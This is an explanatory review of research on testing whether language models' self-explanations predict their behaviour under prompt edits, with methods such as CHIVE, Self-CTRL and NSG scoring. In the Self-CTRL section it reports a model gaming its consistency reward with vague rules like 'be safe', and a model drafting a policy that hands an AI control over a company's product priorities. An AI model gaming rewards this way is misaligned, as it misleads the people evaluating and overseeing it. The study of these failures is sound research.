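Anything in a prompt, such as a variable name or the order of a list, can cause a chatbot to give an odd answer. An experimenter can search for the cause by trying different edits to the prompt and checking how the answers change. Karvonen and colleagues automated this search in a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). Each edit can also serve as a test counterfactual, because CHIVE has already measured its effect on the explained model.

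### How CHIVE investigates an answer

Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and about 9% involve tools or system instructions. The explained model answers each prompt 30 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, rates how unexpected the behavior in these answers is on a scale from 1 to 5. If the rating is at least 3 and the behavior occurs in at least 30% of the answers, Opus writes a yes/no question that identifies it, such as whether an answer contains a particular error. Every measurement in the investigation uses this same question.

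Opus then works as an agent. It proposes a cause, edits the prompt to test it, collects 30 new answers and uses the result to choose the next edit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the fixed question to every answer. The agent tries about 10 to 15 edits for evaluation data and 5 to 8 for training data. Finally, Opus reviews the evidence in a fresh call and scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. For evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues averaged five such scores and kept investigations with an average of at least 8. Each investigation cost about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model being explained.

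In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the rounded product is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 answers contained this kind of mistake. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, only 1 of 30 answers did. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused Gemma to treat the first number as the highest possible result.

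Experiments can also find causes that the explained model's own account would not suggest. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first in the list. When the agent moved it to the end, Qwen3-8B picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

### Selecting items by their outcome

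Karvonen and colleagues turn these experiments into yes/no test items. Each item describes an edit and asks whether it would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the measured rate by at least 50 points, and "no" if it changed the rate by at most 15. Edits with effects between 15 and 50 points aren't used. Each investigation supplies at most two "yes" items and two "no" items. The model that writes the descriptions isn't shown the results, so its wording can't reveal them.

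Here is how these thresholds would classify the agent's edits to the randomNum prompt, where the original error rate was 87%:

| Edit | Error rate after the edit | Change in points | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | Effective |
| Rename only "min" | 7% | 80 | Effective |
| Rename only "max" | 17% | 70 | Effective |
| Use the names "range" and "offset" | 20% | 67 | Effective |
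| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% | 43 | Excluded |
| Use the names "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | Excluded |
| Add a comment explaining the parameters | 73% | 13 | Ineffective |
| Show the function without the other code | 93% | 7 | Ineffective |

The gap between the thresholds makes the labels more reliable. With 30 answers before an edit and 30 after, the measured change has a standard error of up to 13 points. An edit measured at 30 points could easily have a true effect of 20 or 40, so labeling it would be little better than guessing.

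But the gap also removes some of the most informative edits. The names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest bounds, caused fewer errors than "max" and "min" but far more than neutral names. An explanation that conveyed this gradation would get no credit for it. Asking Gemma to find bugs halved the error rate, yet the agent's report lists as refuted the related hypothesis that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug. Karvonen and colleagues take their labels only from the measured changes and don't treat these reports as ground truth.

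The 50-point threshold can exclude an edit that reveals the whole cause of an error. If the error occurs in 40% of answers and an edit eliminates it, the error rate falls by only 40 points.

Simulators therefore only have to distinguish very large effects from very small ones, which is easier than predicting the effect of an arbitrary edit. But the ineffective edits are harder to dismiss than random changes, because the agent tried them as plausible causes. It's unclear which of these matters more. The resulting accuracy is useful for comparing explanations on the same items, but it doesn't estimate how well someone could predict the effects of their own edits.

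### The three filters

Karvonen and colleagues then use language models to apply three filters. The first rates how concrete the proposed mechanism is from 1 to 4 and keeps items that score at least 3. It would reject a vague pattern, such as a model choosing a certain character name whenever a story contains three particular elements. The second has an agent redo the edit from its description and keeps the item if the result is the same. The third removes confounded edits, which change several things at once.

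Only 1,294 of 4,433 items about Gemma remained after filtering and balancing, and 1,076 of 3,972 about Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The concreteness filter and a step that balanced effective and ineffective edits caused most of the loss. The other two filters each removed roughly a tenth of what was left.

To check whether the filters mattered, Karvonen and colleagues repeated two of their evaluations without them. One evaluation tested tools that interpret a model's internal activity. With or without the filters, a predictor with access to these tools did no better than one that saw only the conversation.

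The other evaluation tested models that they had trained to predict how edits would change their own behavior. They compared these models with Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had no such training. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen effective edit a higher probability than a randomly chosen ineffective one. Guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the trained model's AUROC minus that of Opus:

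| Trained model | With filters | Without filters | Vague mechanisms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001 | +0.015 | +0.026 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | +0.013 | +0.033 | +0.041 |

With the filters, neither trained model differs clearly from Opus. Without them, both are slightly better than Opus, mainly because of the vague mechanisms that the concreteness filter removes. Filtering therefore doesn't change the conclusion about interpretability tools, but it slightly changes the comparison between predictors.

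The filters are meant to exclude behavior that no reader could reasonably predict, such as a story's protagonist changing from Sarah to Anna after a minor rewording. But the trained models scored about 0.85 on the vague items, so some of what the filters discard follows a pattern, even if nobody has described it well.

Users also encounter unstable behavior. If an answer depends on trivial details of wording, the most useful explanation may be a warning that it does, but explanations get no credit for that warning in a test without such cases.

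### Training models to explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used the agent's reports to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to explain their own behavior. Each report lists the supported causes, the edits that demonstrate them and the measured effects, followed by the hypotheses that failed. After training, a model writes a similar report when asked why it behaved as it did, but it runs no experiments, so the effects it reports are guesses.

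The five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, had gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations. They also read the trained models' reports and predicted the effects of edits from new investigations. The reports helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate.

The strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation alone, and the reports misled them with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Weak simulators had less accuracy to lose, and even a partly wrong report may have directed them to the relevant part of a long conversation. Whether training improved the explanations therefore depends on which simulator uses them. The evaluations without filters didn't include this test, so the reports might do better or worse on the items the filters discarded.

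### Asking the model for its own counterfactuals

CHIVE needs a capable agent and several hundred answers for each investigation. Asking the explained model what change would alter its answer would take less compute, and the model might have information about itself that an outsider lacks.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne and colleagues put this request to seven models. They built three small tables, on income, house prices and heart disease. Each table had 1,600 to 1,936 records, covering every combination of values for two to four features. The models made a prediction for every record, which showed exactly where each model's answer changed. For each record, the model then had to revise the input so that it would have given the opposite answer. Mayne and colleagues checked the revised input in a new conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier answer.

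An edit is valid if it changes the answer. To find out how much larger a valid edit was than it needed to be, they calculated:

excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest input that changes the answer

They used Gower's distance, which expresses the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averages the fractions. Suppose a model predicts that a house with three bedrooms, two bathrooms, two floors and 3,000 square feet costs less than $1.5 million, and the smallest change that would alter the prediction is an increase to 5,000 square feet. The area changes by 21% of its range and the other three features stay the same, so the distance is 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the table, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, the distance is 0.64, which exceeds the smallest distance by 0.59.

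This house is invented, but the behavior isn't. When OpenAI's o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house 46% of the time. Asking explicitly for the smallest edit produced the opposite problem:

| Result | Any edit that changes the answer | The smallest such edit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid edits on the income data, average of all models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
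| o3's excess distance on income, house prices and heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Edits that exactly matched a smallest possible one, average of all models and tables | 2.9% | 14.9% |

The models' edits were usually too small to change their answer. Unstable answers don't explain this, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits failed under all 50 versions of the income prompt that Mayne and colleagues tried. Difficulty calculating distances can't explain it for the strongest models either, because o3 always identified the nearest of four houses.

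The models seem instead to have trouble predicting their own answers. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to predict how the model would answer the edited question. It often wrote as if another model were making the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reports better results on movie reviews, at least for large models. The smallest Llama model's edits changed its own verdict 4.2% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the largest. But changing "dull" to "engaging" will affect almost any competent model's verdict, so a model needs little self-knowledge to succeed. The researchers also measured how close each edit stayed to the original review, but this doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have changed the verdict.

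One of their prompts asked the model to list the words responsible for its verdict and then change only those. With this prompt, the largest Qwen model made smaller edits that more closely matched the evidence marked by human annotators, but the edits changed its verdict only 82.9% of the time, down from 94.0% with the basic prompt.

### Would these edits make good test items?

An invalid edit can still be a usable test item, because the experimenter runs the explained model on every counterfactual anyway and can record that its answer stayed the same. The larger problem is that the outcomes are too easy to guess.

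When models are free to make any edit, the flip rate (the share of edits that change the model's answer) is close to 100%, but the new answer can be easy to guess without an explanation. For example, anyone could guess that a model will put the largest house above $1.5 million. When models try to make the smallest edit, the flip rate can be too low, and it was only 15% for Llama 3.3 70B's edits to houses.

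Mixing the two kinds of edit would balance the outcomes, but then the size of an edit would often reveal which outcome to expect. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to choose edits of similar size with different outcomes. The sampling method of Mayne, Kang and colleagues avoids this particular problem because its counterfactuals are not designed to change or preserve the answer.

Edits proposed by the explained model are also likely to miss the same factors as its explanations. For example, a model that cited only the software engineer's programming skills would probably not propose changing her sex.

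There is also no clear evidence that a model has special knowledge of which edits matter to it. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on measurements of how prompt edits changed their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted its own behavior only as well as the other model did. Other researchers found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but only in tests with planted hints.

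The model being explained can still propose edits if experiments determine their effects. To make training data, Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3.5-397B-A17B investigate its own behavior. They point out that the labels are valid regardless of the investigator's ability, because they come from new answers rather than its judgment. But the investigator still decides which edits to try, so a model that investigates itself may leave out edits that would expose a cause it hasn't considered. They used Opus as the investigator for all their evaluation data.

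### When the test becomes a training signal

If a model can influence its own test, rewarding it for high scores during training gives it more opportunity to exploit that influence. In Self-CTRL, Pres and colleagues reward a model when its stated rule for a category of requests agrees with its response to one of them. The model writes the rule and the response in separate conversations. Training can change the rules, the responses or both.

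The model doesn't choose the requests. Pres and colleagues trained it on 756 requests from a dataset called SpecEval, covering eight of the ten categories, and held back the other two categories for evaluation. The model can still make the test easier by writing a rule that almost any response satisfies. In early attempts, it often gave the rule "be safe" for every category.

Pres and colleagues therefore asked for specific criteria. They also instructed eight versions of a language model to each favor or reject a particular ethical theory, then had them judge whether the response followed the rule. The more precise the rule, the more these judges should agree.

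A rule can be specific without addressing the issue a request raises. One request asks Llama 3.1 8B to draft a policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over a company's product priorities. After training that changed only its rules, the model still drafted the policy. Its rule for requests about human control over AI now excluded instructions for hacking credit card systems, descriptions of suicide methods and instructions for physical harm. All eight judges found the policy consistent with this rule. The rule correctly implies that the model won't refuse, but it doesn't specifically address AI control.

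Such a rule can also make a later test easier if the generator reads it. Pres and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write requests that the model should refuse according to its rule. The model refused 36% of such requests before training and 92% after. One of the trained model's rules excluded instructions for identity theft, and Gemini wrote a request for help obtaining someone's Social Security number, which most chatbots would probably refuse anyway. Gemini was told to stay close to the boundary drawn by the rule, but when a rule covers severe harms, even requests near the boundary can be easy to classify. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier requests.

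A separate evaluation is more convincing because its requests didn't depend on the rules, so the model couldn't have gained by steering Gemini toward easier ones. Gemini wrote 400 borderline requests, 40 for each category, and predicted the model's responses with and without the rules. NSG rose from −0.09 to 0.81. Since accuracy without the rules was about 73% both before and after training, this means accuracy with the rules rose from about 71% to 95%.

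Another difficulty is that training the responses can make a model safer and more predictable without making its rules more useful. When Pres and colleagues changed only the responses, the failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. But NSG was −0.29, partly because Gemini could now predict 78.5% of the responses without any rule. A model could even refuse everything and state that it does, so Pres and colleagues added a reward for engaging with requests when the rule doesn't call for refusal.

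A fixed set of requests isn't enough if the model responds to them all the same way. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly all the training requests, so vague and specific rules could earn similar rewards, and training only modestly improved how well its rules predicted its behavior. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests near the boundary, where the model refuses some and complies with others. Finding these requires testing each model first, because a set that gets mixed responses from Llama may get nearly the same response every time from Qwen.

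## How much does the score move when the counterfactuals change?

If a model complies with almost every request, anyone can predict its responses by assuming that it will comply again. The same shortcut works on any set of counterfactuals where the explained model rarely changes its answer. A simulator that always repeats the original answer has an accuracy of one minus the flip rate, so when the flip rate is low, an explanation can improve accuracy only slightly.

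### The arithmetic of the flip rate

Suppose that a simulator repeats the original answer when it has no explanation, and that explanations bring its accuracy to 85%. These invented figures show the result at three flip rates:

| Flip rate | Accuracy without explanations | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | −5 points | −0.50 |
| 20% | 80% | 5 points | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 35 points | 0.70 |

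For this simulator, NSG reduces to a short formula:

NSG = 1 − (error rate with explanations / flip rate)

The error rate with explanations is 15% in every row, but the explanations seem harmful when the flip rate is 10% and very useful when it is 50%.

In practice, accuracy with explanations would also depend on the flip rate. Suppose instead that explanations let the simulator spot 70% of the changed answers, but cause it to predict a change for 10% of the unchanged ones. At a flip rate of 20%, its accuracy is 86% and NSG is 0.30. At 50%, accuracy falls to 80% but NSG doubles to 0.60, even though the explanations are just as good at revealing changes.

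Hase and Potts faced this problem with planted cues, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. The cues they used in training changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 35% of exam questions. The cues they held back for testing changed only 16%. A simulator that ignored the cues would therefore be right 65% of the time on one group and 84% on the other. For these counterfactuals they replaced accuracy with a measure called G-mean:

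G-mean = √(share of changed answers predicted correctly × share of unchanged answers predicted correctly)

In the example above, G-mean is √(0.7 × 0.9), or 0.79, at any flip rate. A simulator that always repeats the original answer scores 0.

Results are hard to compare when each kind of counterfactual has its own measure. Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b to write more informative reasoning. The training raised G-mean by 35 points on counterfactuals with planted cues, but raised accuracy by only 2 points on counterfactuals written by a language model. Karvonen and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that strong results with planted cues may overstate how well a method works in general.

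Some of the gap may come from the difference in measures. Suppose training raises the share of changed answers that a simulator correctly predicts from 25% to 75%, while the simulator still wrongly predicts a change for 5% of unchanged answers. G-mean then rises by 36 points, from 0.49 to 0.84. If 16% of answers change, accuracy rises by only 8 points. The planted cues probably still produced the larger improvement, but the difference is likely much smaller than 35 versus 2 suggests.

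### Seven sets from the same questions

The most direct evidence on how the choice of counterfactuals affects the score comes from Hong and Roth's study of StrategyQA. They kept the original questions, explanations and simulators fixed and changed only the follow-up questions.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each generated one set of counterfactual questions. The prompt resembles the one from Chen and colleagues, but it contains only the original question and answer, so the models couldn't tailor their questions to what the explanation covered.

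The other four sets use edits inspired by the philosopher H. P. Grice's four maxims of conversation. He proposed that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs (quantity), say what they believe to be true (quality), stay relevant (relation) and speak clearly (manner).

| Edit | Maxims | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition flip | Quality, relation | GPT-4 adds a hypothetical condition meant to reverse the answer | Would Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 meters higher? |
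| Lexical substitution | Relation, quantity | A related term replaces the key term | "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" |
| Scalar adjustment | Quantity | A stronger or weaker word replaces one such as "all" | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" |
| Contextualization | Relation, manner | One or two relevant facts come first | Is this animal a good pet, given that it is a large wild tiger? |

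Hong and Roth used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a weaker judge and GPT-4.1 as a stronger one. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. The table shows how much GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations raised each judge's accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives the stronger judge's gain when every abstention is scored as a coin flip instead.

| Set | Flip rate | Weaker judge | Stronger judge | Stronger judge, abstentions as coin flips |
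|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 30.1 | 20.5 | 10 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 52.5% | 33.1 | 14.9 | 7 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 51.7% | 30.0 | 18.0 | 9 |
| Presupposition flip | 53.4% | 30.7 | 18.6 | 7 |
| Lexical substitution | 40.1% | 33.2 | 15.1 | 8 |
| Scalar adjustment | 39.7% | 31.1 | 23.4 | 10 |
| Contextualization | 34.9% | 21.5 | 1.0 | 1 |

The same explanations improved the predictions of the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, by 1 to 23 points, depending on the follow-up questions. The gain was smallest for contextualization because the added facts often determine the answer. Without any explanation, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 82.2% of GPT-4's answers to the contextualization questions. The weaker judge predicted only 60.3%, so its predictions had more room to improve.

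Much of the remaining variation comes from how often the judge answers instead of abstaining. On the scalar questions, explanations raised the share that GPT-4.1 answered from 39.2% to 66.1%. If abstentions count as coin flips, six of the seven sets have gains between about 7 and 10 points, and only contextualization falls outside that range.

Some of the weaker judge's published figures are inconsistent. Its overall accuracy should equal the share of questions it answered multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. For lexical substitution with explanations, that product is 65.8%, but the published figure is 71.2%. Using the lower figure would reduce the gain from 33.2 points to 27.8. Hong and Roth's finding that lexical substitution often produced the weaker judge's largest gains is therefore uncertain.

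They also suggest that a set with larger gains is a more informative test of explanations. But gains can also be large because the judge declines to guess without an explanation. A better sign of a useful set is that good explanations score higher on it than bad ones. Chen and colleagues' check with explanations for rejected answers could test whether this holds for each of the seven sets.

Hong and Roth also recorded how often the judges repeated the model's original answer, and they treat less repetition as an improvement. On presupposition flips, GPT-4's post-hoc explanations reduced the weaker judge's repetition by about 24 points. This measure has a similar weakness, because repeating the answer is often correct, as it was on about 65% of the contextualized questions. Hong and Roth consider repetition clearly undesirable when the original answer was factually wrong, but a model that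 was wrong about one question may give the same answer to the next.

### What the human results can support

Hong and Roth also asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. The volunteers saw follow-ups to 50 original questions, first without GPT-4's explanations and then with them. They always had to choose "yes" or "no". Each set received 100 predictions in each round.

| Set | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Change in points |
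|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Contextualization | 76% | 82% | +6 |

The sets clearly differ in difficulty. With 100 predictions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 to 10 points. Without explanations, the accuracy gap between scalar adjustment and presupposition flips is 46 points, with a margin of about 12. The three easiest sets also have the three lowest flip rates, as expected from the arithmetic.

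The data can't show that explanations help more on some sets than on others. Contextualization had the largest gain, 6 points. Suppose six predictions on this set went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong. If switches in either direction were equally likely, an imbalance this large would occur about 3% of the time. With seven improvements and one new mistake, which gives the same gain, the figure is 7%. The gains of 4 points or less can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even if no prediction got worse.

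Across all seven sets, participants made 15 more correct predictions out of 700. This gain is distinguishable from chance only if no more than about 50 predictions switched between right and wrong. This threshold assumes that the predictions were independent, but 28 people made them about follow-ups to the same 50 questions. Participants also saw every question twice, so the second look could explain some of the change. A control group that saw the questions twice without explanations would have provided a check.

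Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both language models and people. In the results section, however, they call the human improvements "modest and uneven", and in the conclusion they refer to "measurable accuracy gains". "Modest and uneven" fits the data best, but the unevenness could be noise. They acknowledge that the study had limited power to detect small effects.

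Explanations barely improved the accuracy of participants' predictions but raised their confidence much more, from an average of 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The language model judges were poor substitutes for these participants. A judge's yes/no predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. People's largest gain came with contextualization, which gave the stronger judge its smallest gain, so a set of counterfactuals that seems uninformative with one kind of simulator may be informative with another.

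Participants' written reasons suggest that explanations tend to help when a follow-up question depends on a criterion stated in the explanation. Participants struggled when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. For example, one explanation was that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and a participant couldn't tell whether that answer would still hold when the follow-up changed the conditions. The average gain for a set should therefore depend on its mix of these two kinds of question.

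### Simulators that expect a change

On presupposition flips, participants were right only 36% of the time without explanations, clearly below the 50% they would get by guessing. One possible reason is that they expected a conspicuous new condition in the question to change GPT-4's answer more often than it did.

Language models acting as simulators also predict changes that don't occur, as the main study by Mayne and colleagues showed. Their figures for each simulator, together with its overall accuracy, are:

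| Simulator | False changes without explanations | False changes with explanations | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 38.8% | 20.4% | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.4% | 18.2% | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.9% | 14.5% | 68.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.0% | 13.2% | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 11.8% | 79.4% | 84.2% |

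The two strongest simulators made only about a sixth as many predictions as the others, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

These figures also show how much of the gain comes from correcting the bias:

gain from fewer false changes = (1 − flip rate) × fall in the false-change rate

For Qwen3-32B, the false-change rate fell by 18.4 points. If half of the counterfactuals changed the explained model's answer, the drop accounts for 9.2 of the 11.9 points that the simulator gained. If only 30% did, it accounts for 12.9 points, more than the whole gain, so the simulator must have become slightly worse at predicting real changes. As long as no more than half of the counterfactuals changed the answer, the drop in false changes accounts for more than half of the gain for all five simulators.

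Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations correct a systematic error in the simulators, and that accuracy with explanations is therefore a better guide to faithfulness than the gap suggests. The correction is useful to anyone who makes the same error. But experimenters could achieve much of it without explanations by telling the simulators that most answers stay the same. A baseline that always repeats the original answer would show how much the explanations add beyond that advice.

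The effect of the flip rate also depends on the simulator's bias. A lower flip rate leaves explanations less to correct if the simulator repeats the original answer by default, but more if it predicts too many changes, because there are more unchanged answers for it to get wrong. With Qwen3-32B's error rates, fewer false changes would add 14.7 points at a flip rate of 20%, compared with 9.2 points at 50%. Two experimenters whose simulators have different biases could therefore disagree about which of two counterfactual sets makes the same explanations more useful.

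### Moving further from the original

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the distance between the original and the counterfactual affects the score. Their main study used neighbors that differed on at most two features. Here they built separate sets with a maximum distance of 1, 3 or 5, drawing 500 pairs from each of six tables for each maximum. Qwen3-32B was the explained model, and four models acted as simulators.

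NSG fell each time the maximum distance increased. Each set could also include pairs closer than its maximum, so the drop would probably be larger between pairs with exactly one difference and pairs with exactly five.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the result to the purpose of a self-explanation, which is to describe how the model decides on inputs similar to a particular one. If an explanation cites a patient's blood pressure and chest pain, it should help predict the model's decision for another patient who differs only in blood pressure. It helps less when the patient also differs in age, sex, cholesterol and heart rhythm.

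More distant counterfactuals differ in more features, so the explained model probably changes its answer more often. That leaves fewer unchanged answers where an explanation can correct a simulator that wrongly predicts a change, so NSG could fall even if the explanations were just as informative about real changes.

The original records probably changed too, because the sampling rule skips any record with fewer than ten neighbors, and a record has fewer neighbors at a distance of 1 than within a distance of 5. The closest set therefore leans more toward people with common combinations of features than the widest set does. An experimenter could isolate the effect of distance by using only originals that qualify at every distance and matching the flip rates across distances.

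Explanations helped on average at every maximum distance in the experiment, so the main finding doesn't depend on one choice of distance. But the size of the benefit changed with the maximum, so an NSG of 35% at a maximum distance of 2 isn't a general measure of how well a model explains itself.

### The set or the task?

Differences between datasets are larger but harder to interpret. Averaged over all 18 explained models, NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes data and 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations had an NSG of 33.7% over all seven datasets but −30.4% on the dilemmas, where they misled simulators more than they helped.

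Models may score higher on the medical data than on the moral dilemmas because the datasets differ, rather than because models explain medical judgments better. A program generated the dilemmas and their counterfactuals, whereas the medical counterfactuals came from records of real patients. Mayne and colleagues caution that the datasets also vary in difficulty, in the diversity of their features and in other ways, which makes it hard to draw practical conclusions from the differences in scores.

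In Mayne and colleagues' test on questions about social stereotypes, NSG was below 10% for both explained models. The test differs from the tables in both its subject and its counterfactual generator, a language model, so it has the same problem. Mayne and colleagues point out that the scores are close to those for the dilemmas, the only main dataset that specifically concerns social biases. That suggests the subject matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect from using counterfactuals written by a language model.

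Separating the effect of the generator from that of the subject would require several generators for the same task. For example, an experimenter could test the same explanations of diabetes predictions on sampled neighbors and on edits by a language model. If NSG were much lower on the edits, the difference would come from the generator. If it stayed near 43%, the low scores on stereotypes would more likely come from the subject.

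Between studies, even more factors change at once. On StrategyQA, post-hoc explanations raised the stronger judge's accuracy by an average of 15.6 points. In Hong and Roth's test with questions about Wikipedia passages, the gain was only 2.8 to 4.5 points. The type of follow-up question differed, but so did the explained models and the simulator. For the Wikipedia questions, the simulator also had to reproduce the model's answer exactly rather than choose between "yes" and "no".

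Changing the simulator can by itself move the score considerably. On the same pairs of questions about passages, Llama 3 8B's chain-of-thought raised exact predictions by 24.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the simulator and by 17.9 points with DeepSeek-R1. Two studies' results can therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to their counterfactuals.

### Answers that vary by chance

Some prediction errors would remain even if the explanations were perfect, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. If it answers "yes" 60% of the time, the best strategy is always to predict "yes", which is still wrong 40% of the time. Two runs on the same input would disagree 48% of the time, so some of the changes counted in a flip rate can be random rather than caused by the counterfactual.

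To find out how much this matters, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer every counterfactual many times. They then calculated the score of an imaginary simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer to each counterfactual. This is the highest score any explanation could achieve.

| Explained model | Measured NSG | Highest possible NSG | Share of the possible NSG achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
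| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

Given the accuracy without explanations, these ceilings correspond to about 94% accuracy for Qwen3-32B and 97% for Gemma 3 27B. Random variation therefore explains only a minority of the simulators' remaining errors, but it does affect how the two models compare. Although their measured scores are almost the same, Qwen3-32B's explanations delivered a larger share of the possible benefit.

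The ceiling depends on the counterfactuals as well as the model. A model is likely to answer consistently when a patient is clearly healthy or clearly ill, and less consistently when the signs are mixed. So a set with many borderline patients would have a lower ceiling, even with the same model and explanations.

Experimenters can reduce this noise by scoring predictions against the model's most common answer over several runs, or by asking simulators to predict how often the model gives each answer. Both methods take many more runs than a test with one answer per input, and the first gives a simulator no credit for recognizing that an answer is close to a coin flip.

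## Do rankings of models and explanation types survive a change of counterfactuals?

People often use simulatability scores to decide which of two models explains itself better. For that purpose, it may not matter that a gain falls from 23 points to 1 when the follow-up questions change, because the comparison fails only if the models' order changes. If every model's gain falls by a similar amount, the order stays the same.

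### A measure of agreement between rankings

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings of the same items agree. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if they cancel out completely. To calculate it, add up the ranks each item received, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. For m rankings of n items:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

The precision scores from Chen and colleagues provide an example. They tested two models with two types of explanation on two tasks, which gives two rankings of four items:

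| Explanations | StrategyQA (rank) | Preference task (rank) | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, post-hoc | 83.9% (1) | 91.5% (2) | 3 |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 81.1% (2) | 93.0% (1) | 3 |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 77.3% (3) | 86.3% (3) | 6 |
| GPT-3.5, post-hoc | 76.8% (4) | 85.2% (4) | 8 |

The average total is 5, so S is 4 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 18, and W is 216/240, or 0.9.

With only two rankings, 0.9 is less impressive than it looks, because random rankings have an average W of 1/m, which here is 0.5. It helps to convert W into the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings, which is 0 for unrelated orders however many there are:

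average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

For this example it is 0.8.

Mayne and colleagues used W to check whether their five simulators ranked the 18 explained models in the same order. W was 0.75, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.69. When they averaged the scores within each possible group of four simulators and compared the groups' rankings, W rose to 0.95. But any two groups share three simulators, so their rankings could hardly differ. The 0.75 is better evidence, but only about changing the simulator, because all five used the same counterfactuals.

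### Agreement across seven sets

Hong and Roth's StrategyQA tables allow the same calculation for a change of counterfactuals. They tested three models with two types of explanation, and their seven sets of follow-up questions each give a ranking of these six combinations by how much the explanations raised a judge's accuracy. Across the seven sets, W is about 0.6 with the stronger judge and about 0.2 with the weaker one, and the average correlations are roughly 0.55 and 0.05. Some of the published accuracies don't match the answer rates listed beside them, but recalculating the gains from those rates leaves the stronger judge's W at about 0.6 and lowers the weaker judge's.

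The ranking of whose explanations help most is moderately consistent across sets with the stronger judge, but with the weaker judge, the ranking on one set is almost useless for predicting the ranking on another. Some of this disagreement must be noise. For example, on the questions written by GPT-3.5, all six of the weaker judge's gains lie between 25.6 and 30.1 points, so small errors could easily reorder them.

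At least one reversal is too large to dismiss in this way. It concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explained models, with the weaker judge and both types of explanation averaged:

| Follow-up questions | Explained model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 43.3% | 68.0% | 24.7 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 48.0% | 80.4% | 32.4 | 0.62 |
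| Contextualization | GPT-3.5 | 32.7% | 61.5% | 28.8 | 0.43 |
| Contextualization | GPT-4 | 59.6% | 81.2% | 21.6 | 0.53 |

GPT-4's explanations produce the larger raw gain on one set but the smaller on the contextualized questions. On those questions, the judge already predicted GPT-4 much better than the other model without explanations, so explanations had less room to improve its predictions. GPT-4 leads in NSG on both sets and in accuracy with explanations on all seven. The reversal therefore comes from comparing raw gains between models with very different baselines, which NSG corrects for.

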